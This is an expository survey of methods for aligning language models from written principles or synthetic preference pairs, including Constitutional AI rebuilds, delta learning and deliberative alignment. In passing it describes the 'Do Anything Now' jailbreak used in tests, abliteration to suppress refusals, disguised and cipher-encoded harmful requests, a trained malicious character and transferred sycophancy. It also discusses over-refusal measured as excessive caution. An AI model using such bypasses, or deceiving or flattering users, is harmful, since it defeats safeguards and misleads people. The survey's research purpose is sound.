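RLCD won by a wide margin when the smaller model generated the preference pairs. When the larger model generated them, RLCD's lead among human raters nearly disappeared, and GPT-4 chose outlines from the model trained on AI-labelled pairs more often.

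Yang and colleagues also tested RLCD's pairs with LLaMA's own judgments in place of the built-in labels. When LLaMA-7B generated the pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the built-in labels 86% of the time on harmlessness, 86% on helpfulness and 89% on outlines. When LLaMA-30B generated them, those figures fell to 55%, 47% and 36%. LLaMA-7B could apparently write a bad answer on request but couldn't reliably recognise one, whereas LLaMA-30B could do both. RLCD was therefore most useful to groups whose models were too weak to act as judges.

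Length may explain part of RLCD's lead on helpfulness. When a 7B model generated the preference pairs, the RLCD model's answers averaged 118 tokens, compared with 35 for the AI-labelled model. But the longer answers were sometimes clearly better. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLCD model listed inventions, while the AI-labelled model replied only that he was an American inventor and businessman.

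The AI judge in these tests also worked without exemplars, although Bai and colleagues had used them. When the researchers added exemplars at 30B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on AI labels to RLCD's model on harmlessness in 58% of comparisons. However, the model trained on AI labels often gave the same vague apology whatever the request, even to a user who had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. GPT-4 found RLCD's model more helpful in 57% of comparisons.

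### A draft and its revision

Critique and revision also produce a preference pair, with the draft as the rejected answer and the revision as the preferred one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) trained on these pairs with DPO. Constitutional AI instead fine-tuned on the revised answers and collected preference pairs separately.

The paper applies this method, direct principle feedback, to a narrow problem. A developer might build a chatbot for applicants to British universities and tell it not to discuss American ones. If a user mentions Stanford, the chatbot may well start praising it. The paper calls the forbidden topic a pink elephant, because telling people not to think of one makes them do so.

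GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of rival topics, such as Nike and Adidas, with one topic in each pair forbidden. StableBeluga2-70B, an open assistant model, wrote conversations in which the chatbot ends up mentioning the forbidden topic. The same model then critiqued the last reply and rewrote it without the mention. The researchers discarded a draft and its revision if the draft didn't mention the forbidden topic or the revision still did. The full dataset has 162,000 conversations.

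Before training, OpenHermes-13B, an assistant built on LLaMA-2, mentioned the forbidden topic in 34% of test replies, whether or not its instructions prohibited it. After training, the rate was still 34% without the instruction but only 15% with it. With the instruction, GPT-4 mentioned the topic in 13% of replies and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat in 25%. OpenHermes-13B had therefore learned to follow the rule in its prompt, including for topics it hadn't trained on, rather than to avoid a fixed list of topics.

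This is an unusually easy case for built-in labels, because software can check whether a reply mentions Adidas but can't easily check whether a revision is more ethical than the draft. The data also came from GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter assistant, so the method reduced the need for judging but still relied on stronger models.

### Matching answers to principles

RLCD and direct principle feedback both mark one response in each pair as preferred. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) presents SAMI, a method that trains a model without these preference labels. SAMI is based on the idea that a base model's answers already depend slightly on the principles in its prompt, and it strengthens that dependence.

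Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. SAMI tries to raise $I(Y;C\mid X)$, the information that a response $Y$ carries about the list of principles $C$ behind it, given the request $X$. If this is high, a reader could tell from the response which principles the model had been given. The exact quantity is too hard to compute, so SAMI raises a lower bound. For a request $x$, it samples $N$ lists of principles $c_1,\dots,c_N$, and the model writes a response $y_j$ under each. Training then increases

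$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac1N\sum_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,c_j)}+\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac1N\sum_{k}\pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}\right]$$

averaged over requests. The first fraction compares a response with the other responses under the same principles. The second compares how likely the response is under its own principles and under the others.

The experiments used two lists at a time. If a response is equally likely under both lists, the second logarithm is 0. If the response is three times as likely under its own list as under the other, the fraction is 3 divided by the average of 3 and 1, which is 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.41. The logarithm reaches its maximum, 0.69, when the response is possible only under its own list.

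One list of principles may ask for harmless answers and the other for harmful ones. SAMI treats both lists the same way, so the model also learns to give harmful answers when the principles call for them. As with SALMON's negated principles, the training teaches the model to follow the principles it is given, and the developer has to supply good ones when using it. The researchers withheld the responses to harmful requests because of the risk of misuse.

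Fränken and colleagues updated Mistral-7B, an open base model, only 12 times, using about 1,500 requests. With GPT-4 as judge and a correction for length, the trained model beat the original on 66% of helpfulness requests and 77% of harmlessness requests. It also beat Mistral's own instruction-trained version on 54% and 57% of these requests, respectively, but with 250 requests per test, the 54% could easily be due to chance.

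SAMI also worked on principles the model hadn't been trained on. The researchers trained Llama-3-70B to summarise posts under 15 principles, such as talking like a pirate, and tested it on five others. The trained model beat the base model 63% of the time on the new principles and 60% on the old ones.

The paper describes this as alignment without preference labels, demonstrations or human oversight. But Claude 3 Opus or the instruction-trained Mistral wrote the principles, and both models had already been through alignment training. SAMI can also produce gibberish if training goes on too long, and it needs a base model that already connects principles with behaviour at least weakly.

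### Ranking answers by who wrote them

The two answers in a pair can also come from different models. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) assumed that larger models give better answers, as do prompts with more or better exemplars. They collected answers to about 10,000 requests from five combinations of LLaMA model and prompt, then ranked the answers by these assumptions. In the table below, "standard" exemplars are conversations from Askell and colleagues' prompt, while "fuller" exemplars are longer and better formatted. The last column shows how often each combination beat Alpaca-7B in 160 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

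| Assumed rank | Model | Exemplars | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-30B | 3 fuller | 77 |
| 2 | LLaMA-30B | 5 standard | 39 |
| 3 | LLaMA-13B | 3 standard | 17 |
| 4 | LLaMA-7B | 3 standard | 12 |
| 5 | LLaMA-7B | 1 standard | 12 |

The order holds at the top, but the bottom three are nearly tied, so many labels between them must be close to random. The rule also doesn't cover cases where the smaller model has the better exemplars. LLaMA-7B with the fuller exemplars won 52 comparisons, more than LLaMA-30B with the standard ones. The researchers avoided such cases by giving the best exemplars only to the largest model.

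Two filters then reduced the set to about 13,000 pairs. The first removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and kept a pair only if the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one or longer than the average minus half a standard deviation. The second kept a pair only if a separate reward model also scored the preferred answer higher.

A reward model trained on these pairs matched human helpfulness labels 65.2% of the time. Without the length and phrase filter, accuracy fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% that comes from always choosing the longer answer. Without the second filter, accuracy was 63.3%. That filter uses a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users vote on answers. Kim and colleagues leave these pairs out of their count of 18 human annotations (10 seed prompts and 8 demonstrations). The pairs are hidden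 supervision, although the filter improved accuracy by only about two points.

The reward model then chose the best of four answers at each step of simulated conversations. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on about 20,000 of these conversations and then applied PPO. Human raters preferred the final model, ALMoST, to Alpaca on 55% of the 80 Vicuna questions. Against Vicuna-7B, it won 25% and tied 25%. On the HHH evaluation it scored 68.8%, between Alpaca's 62.9% and Vicuna's 74.7%. This was a respectable result for 2023, given that LLaMA had written all the training answers.

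### The delta learning hypothesis

Kim and colleagues used models larger than the one they trained. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that larger models aren't necessary. They proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even when neither answer is better than its own.

In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4. DPO taught the model to move in the direction of the difference between the answers, far beyond either example, rather than to copy them as fine-tuning did.

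The main test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model ready for preference training, and the prompts from its original preference data. Qwen-2.5-3B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen-2.5-1.5B the rejected ones. The original data contained answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o labelled those answers at a cost of about $10,000. Training on the small models' pairs raised the average score across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

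The researchers also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Suppose $\theta^*$ is the ideal set of parameters, scaled to length 1, and $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameters of the better and worse teacher. Preference training moves the student, on average, in the direction $\theta_c/\|\theta_c\|-\theta_r/\|\theta_r\|$. The part of this movement that points towards the ideal is

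$$\cos(\theta_c,\theta^*)-\cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)$$

In this setting a higher cosine means higher accuracy, so the difference is positive whenever the first teacher is better, even if both are poor. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. With thousands of parameters, random errors rarely line up with the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops early enough. For example, a student that is right 80% of the time can usually learn from teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time.

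Ai2, the nonprofit lab behind the open OLMo models, adopted the method for its next release. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that answers which had stopped being useful for fine-tuning became useful again when the developers paired them with much worse ones. For the 7B Instruct model, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones in 125,000 pairs, and GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers in another 125,000. The method also seems to extend to reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), DPO on pairs from weaker models improved reasoning about as much as DPO on DeepSeek-R1's answers sorted by correctness.

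Delta learning departs somewhat from written principles. It uses model size as a proxy for general quality, which developers cannot edit to define what "better" means. The Qwen models had also already been trained as assistants, so the pairs pass on whatever supervision those models received.

### Wrong labels

The assumed order of a preference pair is right only on average. Yang and colleagues checked RLCD's labels against a reward model trained on human preferences. For pairs generated by LLaMA-7B, the labels matched the reward model 54% of the time on harmlessness and 68% on helpfulness. For pairs from LLaMA-30B, they matched it 60% and 74% of the time. These rates are low, but AI labels did worse in every case, matching the reward model 44% to 66% of the time.

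In a simple model, answer quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the positive prompt raises the average by $d$. The built-in label is then right with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 3 gives 98% accuracy, but most pairs would then be too easy to teach the reward model much. The measured accuracies correspond to gaps of only about 0.1 to 0.9, so the prompts changed LLaMA's answers less than their wording suggests.

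*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that a positive prompt doesn't guarantee a better answer. Its remedy is to reintroduce a judge by having the model score its own pairs, using the same contrasting prompts that generated them.

Size labels look more reliable, at least for general requests. Geng and colleagues found that these labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, and that using GPT-4o's labels instead didn't improve the average. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared size labels with known correct answers and found that their accuracy varied by task. When exactly one answer was correct, the larger model had written it 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Pairs with exactly one correct answer made up less than a quarter of the data, and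 in most of the others both answers were wrong. The paper also found that, for the ZeroSearch family of search models, pairs preferring the 7B model's answers to the 3B model's did not improve a stronger model.

### Style that gives the label away

Some errors don't average out. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit that differs between them predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of preferred answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, then guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

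$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If 80% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones contain bullet points, a guess at which answers are preferred, based only on bullet points, is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in formatting persists. DPO can then lower its loss by training the model to use bullet points instead of giving better answers. The experiment with bold headings shows how much DPO can amplify a small stylistic difference.

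In their tests, preference data built the usual way, with answers from many models and an AI judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the models they trained. Geng and colleagues had much better results, matching the performance of judged data on a 7B OLMo 2 model. The two studies used different generators and benchmarks, and the models trained in the later tests were mostly smaller or older, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

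Preference pairs can pass on a habit that isn't visible in any single answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists that it is wrong. OLMo 3's rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. It reached 35% when the model was trained on only the delta learning pairs, and fell to 0.6% when the labels on those pairs were reversed. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

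Almost nothing in the data shows this behaviour. Only 11 conversations include a user correcting a fact, and in none of them does the model wrongly give in. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. The proof for the simple classifier assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so this error remains in the difference between the larger and smaller teachers. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised the sycophancy rate by less than half as much, probably because they mixed responses from many models.

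RLCD is less exposed to this problem because the same model writes both answers, but it isn't immune. In early runs, its model learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", and the researchers removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts.

### Answers far from the model's own

DPO's loss falls if the preferred answer becomes more likely, but it also falls if both answers become less likely and the rejected one drops further. The second outcome is harmful when both answers are good.

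Geng and colleagues saw signs of it when they paired Qwen-2.5-72B with the 32B or 14B version. Of 21 combinations of Qwen models, only these two made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse, and both answers in the pairs became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers much better than its own. Very weak preferred answers are less harmful. Those from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which scored 11 points below Tülu-3-8B-SFT, still improved it by 2.1 points, though this was less than expected from the size of the delta.

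The preferred answers also have to be sufficiently better than the rejected ones. Performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off. If the rejected answers are clearly worse, a developer therefore gains little from a stronger model once its answers are about as good as the trained model's own.

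## Rebuilding Constitutional AI with open-weight models

By early 2024, good open-weight assistants were easy to get, and researchers had begun rebuilding Constitutional AI with them. Most used models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, compared with roughly 52 billion in the original. The resulting models generally give fewer harmful answers, but the side effects are less clear because some projects measured only harm.

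### A recipe for a 7-billion-parameter model

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) gives a complete recipe with code and data. The researchers chose Mistral-7B-Instruct to write the data because it follows instructions well and has few guardrails, so its first drafts would often be harmful. They took about 42,600 prompts from Anthropic's public preference data, most of them attempts to provoke bad behaviour. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer, critiqued it under one of Anthropic's principles and rewrote it. For example, when asked how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store, it first advised choosing a target phone, then revised its answer to say that theft is unethical and illegal.

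With only the principles in the prompt, many revisions opened with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", which a model trained on them would learn to repeat. The researchers therefore added worked examples of clean revisions to the prompt. The critiques also sometimes missed harm in the draft.

Half of the prompts were used for supervised fine-tuning, with the revision as the target response. The other half were used to build preference pairs for DPO. The revision was always preferred to the draft, so no model was needed to compare them.

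The researchers used this data, which Mistral-7B-Instruct had written, to train the Mistral-7B base model. They also mixed in UltraChat, a public set of conversations written by ChatGPT, to keep the model helpful. Adding 15% of the constitutional data to the full UltraChat set raised the fine-tuned model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face attributes the gain mostly to Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose general helpfulness probably carried over through its revisions. After DPO, the scores varied more but showed no clear drop.

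### What ten prompts can show

The researchers tested safety by reading the models' answers to ten held-out prompts on topics such as poisoning someone or stealing a neighbour's pet. They repeated the test with a safety instruction, with a jailbreak that tells the model to play an assistant that can "Do Anything Now", and with both. They also trained a sarcastic version by rewriting two principles to ask for humour. The table shows how many of the ten answers avoided undesirable content.

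| Model | Prompt alone | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Constitutional, SFT only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Sarcastic, SFT only | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Sarcastic, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

If the constitutional model were no safer than the baseline, chance would produce a gap as large as 10 to 5 only about 3% of the time, so the training probably helped. But ten prompts are far too few to estimate how often the model fails. A model that complied with one harmful request in five would pass all ten about 11% of the time. All ten requests also call for caution, so a model that refused everything would pass them all.

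DPO made no difference to the ordinary constitutional model in this test. The DPO stage seems to have gone on too long, judging by the training log in the released model's card, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*. After one pass through the data, the model ranked 66% of held-out pairs correctly. Two more passes raised this only to 67%, while the loss on those pairs rose from 0.51 to 0.63, so the model was growing more confident about pairs it got wrong. By the end, it was much less likely to produce even the preferred answers than before DPO. The researchers found that the sarcastic DPO model was over-trained too, and recommended the version with fine-tuning alone.

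Some of the sarcastic training data also failed at its purpose. One prompt asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store. The revised answer mocks the user but still recommends night, when fewer people are around.

### Looping in Llama 3-8B

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, kept the original method's separate judging stage. Zhang first trained Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, using a dataset of GPT-4 answers. The model then answered harmful questions from Anthropic's data, and critiqued and revised each answer once. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer according to one of the principles. This gave 5,000 training pairs for DPO.

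On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. That is a large improvement, but the final model still complied with many of the requests. Its MT-Bench score dropped from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. The first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63.

The model also sometimes couldn't end an answer. It would offer further help, wish the user a great day, add a smiley, and then repeat the same lines over and over. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. On this account, the model learned repetition from the emojis and applied it to whole sentences. This repetition might also explain the poor second-turn scores, since the repeated farewells in the first answer stay in the conversation when the model writes its second,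 though Zhang didn't test this.

Zhang calls the problem model collapse and suggests that small models may be unable to improve themselves. The term usually means the decline of models trained repeatedly on generated text, but Zhang ran a two-stage method only once. Zhang also didn't train a larger model on the same data for comparison. Hugging Face used prompts from the same source with a model of nearly the same size and reported no looping. A more capable assistant, with clean examples in its prompt, wrote the revisions, and Hugging Face mixed them with ordinary conversations. Bad training data therefore seems at least as likely a cause as size. Even so, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites the result as a risk for smaller models in general.

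Zhang's later student project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, repeated sentences, multiple sign-offs and broken endings from the data. The model had instructions to leave the meaning and any refusal unchanged. It cleaned the revisions before fine-tuning and then both answers in each preference pair before GPT-4o judged them, about 22,000 responses in all.

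During DPO on the cleaned data, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 32% to 68%. Zhang reports that the run did not collapse, but the only evidence is training curves. These measure how the model scores fixed text, whereas looping appears when the model writes its own. Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, attack success and repetition but has not reported running them, so it is unknown whether the cleaning stopped the looping.

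### Revising without a critique

*Multilingual Constitutional AI* (Bevan, 2024) rebuilt the method in eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Filipino, with Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. The 7,000 harmful prompts came labelled by type of harm, and Bevan inserted these labels into the principles so that the model checked for the most likely harm.

Safety training interferes with this method, because a model that refuses immediately produces no harmful draft to revise. Bevan therefore generated the data with an "abliterated" version of the assistant, in which other developers had suppressed the internal signal that leads to refusals. Even this version gave harmful answers to only 45% of the test prompts, so many of the drafts were probably already harmless.

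GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers to 600 test prompts:

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline, general data only | 31% |
| Trained on critiques and revisions | 25% |
| Trained on revisions without critiques | 14% |
| Mistral's own assistant | 25% |

Skipping the critique worked much better, although Anthropic had found that critiques helped small models. Bevan suspects that data quality explains the difference. The model added stray comments about the revision more often when it had written a critique first, and neither worked examples nor automatic filtering removed them all.

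The baseline had no DPO stage, so some of the improvement over it may come from DPO on the general data. But both constitutional models had the same training stages, so the 11-point gap between them must come mostly from the revisions. Bevan didn't test helpfulness, and a model that had become more evasive would also have scored well.

### Which principles to use

Most of these projects borrowed Anthropic's principles, but *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose them. The researchers collected 185 principles from AI research and psychology and had Llama-3-8B use each one to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations. The model's choices matched people's preferences 57.8% of the time on average, with individual principles ranging from 51% to 62.5%. Positive wording, such as asking for the most reliable response, gave 27% higher odds of a match than negative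 wording, such as asking for the least unreliable one. That increase would raise a 55% match rate to about 61%.

The researchers then grouped principles that tend to favour the same answers, using a technique from psychology that groups questionnaire items people tend to answer alike. This allowed them to cut Anthropic's 58 principles to 15. They trained one model with each list using ORPO, which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one step. The training used about 11,000 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data and no revisions.

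| Test | Baseline | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 44.7% | 58.0% | 67.9% |
| Refusing misuse | 49.3% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 56.0% | 42.0% | 39.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.8% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 46.0% | 49.2% | 48.4% |

The short list worked about as well as the long one, and both models became less likely to refuse harmless requests. This is better evidence than most of the rebuilds provide, because a model can't do well on tests of both misuse and excessive caution just by refusing more.

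Kyrychenko and colleagues also checked whether the models followed their principles. Another copy of Llama-3-8B compared each model's answers with the baseline's, one principle at a time. Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained models won only about 46% of the comparisons. They did well on avoiding aggression (63%) but badly on putting humanity first (about 25%). Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates are negatively worded, while eight of the ten with the lowest are positively worded. The researchers conclude that models handle specific prohibitions better than broad ideals, though the lowest-scoring principle, on ethical sensitivity, is negatively worded.

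The wording that best matched people's preferences was the one the trained models followed least. The data may partly explain this, since Anthropic's harmlessness conversations offer many chances to avoid something bad but few to benefit humanity.

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether the text of a constitution matters. They trained Mistral-7B twice with the same procedure, changing only the ten principles. In one version, a language model had inferred the principles from people's preferences between answers. In the other, half of the principles came from the reasons people gave for those preferences, and half from survey answers about how AI should behave.

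Each model learned from revisions of answers to 2,000 harmful prompts, and then from nearly 4,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%) and on a test of social bias. But on 100 harmful prompts, the model with the survey-based principles made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model.

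Differences between the two lists of principles explain much of the gap. The inferred principles cover clarity, detail and relevance but not harm. One of the survey-based principles forbids false or harmful information, and another calls for ethical standards. People comparing two ordinary answers rarely have a reason to mention safety, because the assistants that wrote them already behave fairly safely. A constitution inferred from such choices can therefore omit the rules that matter most when someone asks for something dangerous.

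The revision prompt told both models to refuse unsafe requests, whatever the principles said. This instruction didn't make up for the lack of a refusal rule in the constitution. The researchers classified the 200 answers themselves, which leaves some room for bias, but the difference is large.

People also preferred the survey-based constitution as a whole, by 41 to 10. When Bell and colleagues showed the principles one at a time to another group, that group had no clear preference for either set.

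### Training a character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used constitutions to shape an assistant's personality. Each constitution contains about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers wrote 11 constitutions, for characters ranging from loving to sarcastic to malicious, and trained three open assistants of 4 to 8 billion parameters on each.

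A larger open model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts with the constitution in its context, and the model being trained answers the same prompts without it. DPO then always treats the larger model's answer as the preferred one. The method drops critique, revision and judging, and instead distills from a stronger teacher.

Next, the trained model generates 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. The researchers fine-tune it on this text so that it learns details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

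In a test of how well the character lasts, the original assistant wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. A classifier then had to recognise the character from the second reply. After distillation alone, the classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.84 for Gemma 3 4B. After further training on data the models wrote themselves, the scores rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

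The character affects how the model answers more than what it says. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama replies only that it can't help. The caring version gently suggests healthier approaches, and the sarcastic one jokes about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger before mentioning legal supplements.

Maiya and colleagues report little effect on general abilities except for the malicious character, whose constitution calls for subtly misleading advice. This is mostly right, but Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% with both benevolent characters they tested, well beyond the margin of error. The malicious models also show that the method will instil whatever the constitution describes.

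### A national charter

*Apertus* (2025) presents the largest models in this group, open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters from a Swiss national research initiative, and describes their training on controversial topics as a Constitutional AI approach. The developers wrote a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. In training, they used the charter only to score answers, and the model didn't critique or revise them.

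The scores came from Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It read the whole charter, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The developers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each, so an even split between 6 and 7 counted as 6.5. They also had Qwen compare the five best answers directly.

For each prompt, the model in training supplied ten reference answers. An answer's reward $R_q$ is the share of these ten that score no higher than it does. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, training then shrinks the squared difference between the two sides of

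$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z,\qquad Z=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) starts from the same equation as DPO, but its rewards are ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. This gives the normalizing term $Z$ a simple formula, so the model can learn from one answer at a time instead of pairs. The developers found that QRPO matched DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model and beat it on the larger one.

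In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article of the charter. This is strong support, though few people were likely to oppose articles that call for accuracy and courtesy. The survey didn't test whether Qwen applies the charter as a Swiss reader would. For uncontroversial topics, the developers used an existing reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, so the charter guided only part of the training.

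*Thomson* (2026) again uses pairs of drafts and revisions, in a stage called Constitutional DPO. Human experts curated some of the pairs, and three open models produced the rest by rewriting the original answers to follow a "Public AI Constitution".

### Penal law as a constitution

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) takes its principles from the French penal code and applies them without training. Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorts each request into one or more of five categories, such as fraud or violence. The model being tested then answers the request, reads the relevant articles of law, critiques its answer and revises it once.

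The researchers compared this with four rounds of critique and revision under Anthropic's principles, also without training. They used 1,000 requests disguised to get past safety measures, with GPT-5 as the main judge. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Model | First answer | Anthropic's principles | Penal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
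| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |

The legal version also took less than half as long, because it needs only one round. But the law may not explain all of the legal version's advantage. Its revision prompt forbids anything that could encourage harm, "even in a fictional or creative context", which helps against disguised requests. The classifier also tells the model what kind of harm to look for. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the category labels would work as well without the articles. The method has nothing to apply to requests outside the five categories, which the comparison excluded.

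### Changes from the original

| Version | Starting model | Judge in training | Optimiser | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original | Its own assistant, about 52B, trained on human helpfulness labels | A language model, for harmlessness | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones |
| Hugging Face | Mistral-7B, with data from its Instruct version | None | SFT, then DPO | About 21,300 revisions and 21,300 pairs |
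| Zhang, first study | Llama 3-8B, tuned on GPT-4 answers | GPT-4o | SFT, then DPO | 10,000 revisions and 5,000 pairs |
| Zhang, follow-up | Llama 3-8B | GPT-4o, after cleaning by GPT-4o-mini | SFT, then DPO | 9,844 pairs |
| Bevan | Mistral NeMo 12B, with data from an abliterated version | None | SFT, then DPO | 7,000 harmful prompts in eight languages |
| Kyrychenko and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, already tuned with ORPO | Llama-3-8B | ORPO | 11,230 conversations |
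| Maiya and colleagues | Three open assistants, 4B to 8B | None, but GLM 4.5 Air writes the preferred answers | DPO, then SFT | 12,000 self-written texts per character |
| *Apertus* | Its own 8B and 70B models | Qwen3-32B | SFT, then QRPO | Ten reference answers per prompt |
| Bell and colleagues | Mistral-7B, with revisions from its Instruct version | GPT-4.1-mini | SFT, then DPO | 2,000 prompts for revision and about 4,000 pairs |
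| Delage and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | No training | 1,000 test prompts |

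## Training open reasoning models to reason from a written policy

In most of these rebuilds, the developer uses the principles to shape the training data, then trains the model on text that leaves the principles out. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so a developer can instead train them to recall the relevant rules in that chain of thought and apply them to the request.

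### OpenAI's recipe

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained o1 and its other early reasoning models to reason from a written safety policy. OpenAI started with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related prompt, it put the part of the policy for that type of request into the system prompt, and the model wrote its reasoning and an answer. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning, using scores from the same reward model.

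In a published sample, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask how a porn site can take untraceable payments so that the police can't find its owner. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the question, identifies the cipher as a trick and reasons through the policy on illegal behaviour. It then refuses.

OpenAI's recipe is close to the second and third stages of Self-Align. Both delete the rules from the training text, but OpenAI keeps the model's "internal thoughts", which Sun and colleagues removed. OpenAI's model therefore trains on text that cites the policy, and it learns to check a request against the policy before answering.

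OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions. People wrote none of the reasoning or answers used for training, but the method still needs a written policy and prompts sorted by type of harm.

### Policy reasoning from a stronger teacher

Open developers soon had reasoning models to work with, but many were unsafe. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, distilled its R1 model into smaller ones. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that these smaller models gave safe answers only 36% to 68% of the time. OpenAI's policies and data weren't available, so the researchers wrote their own policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

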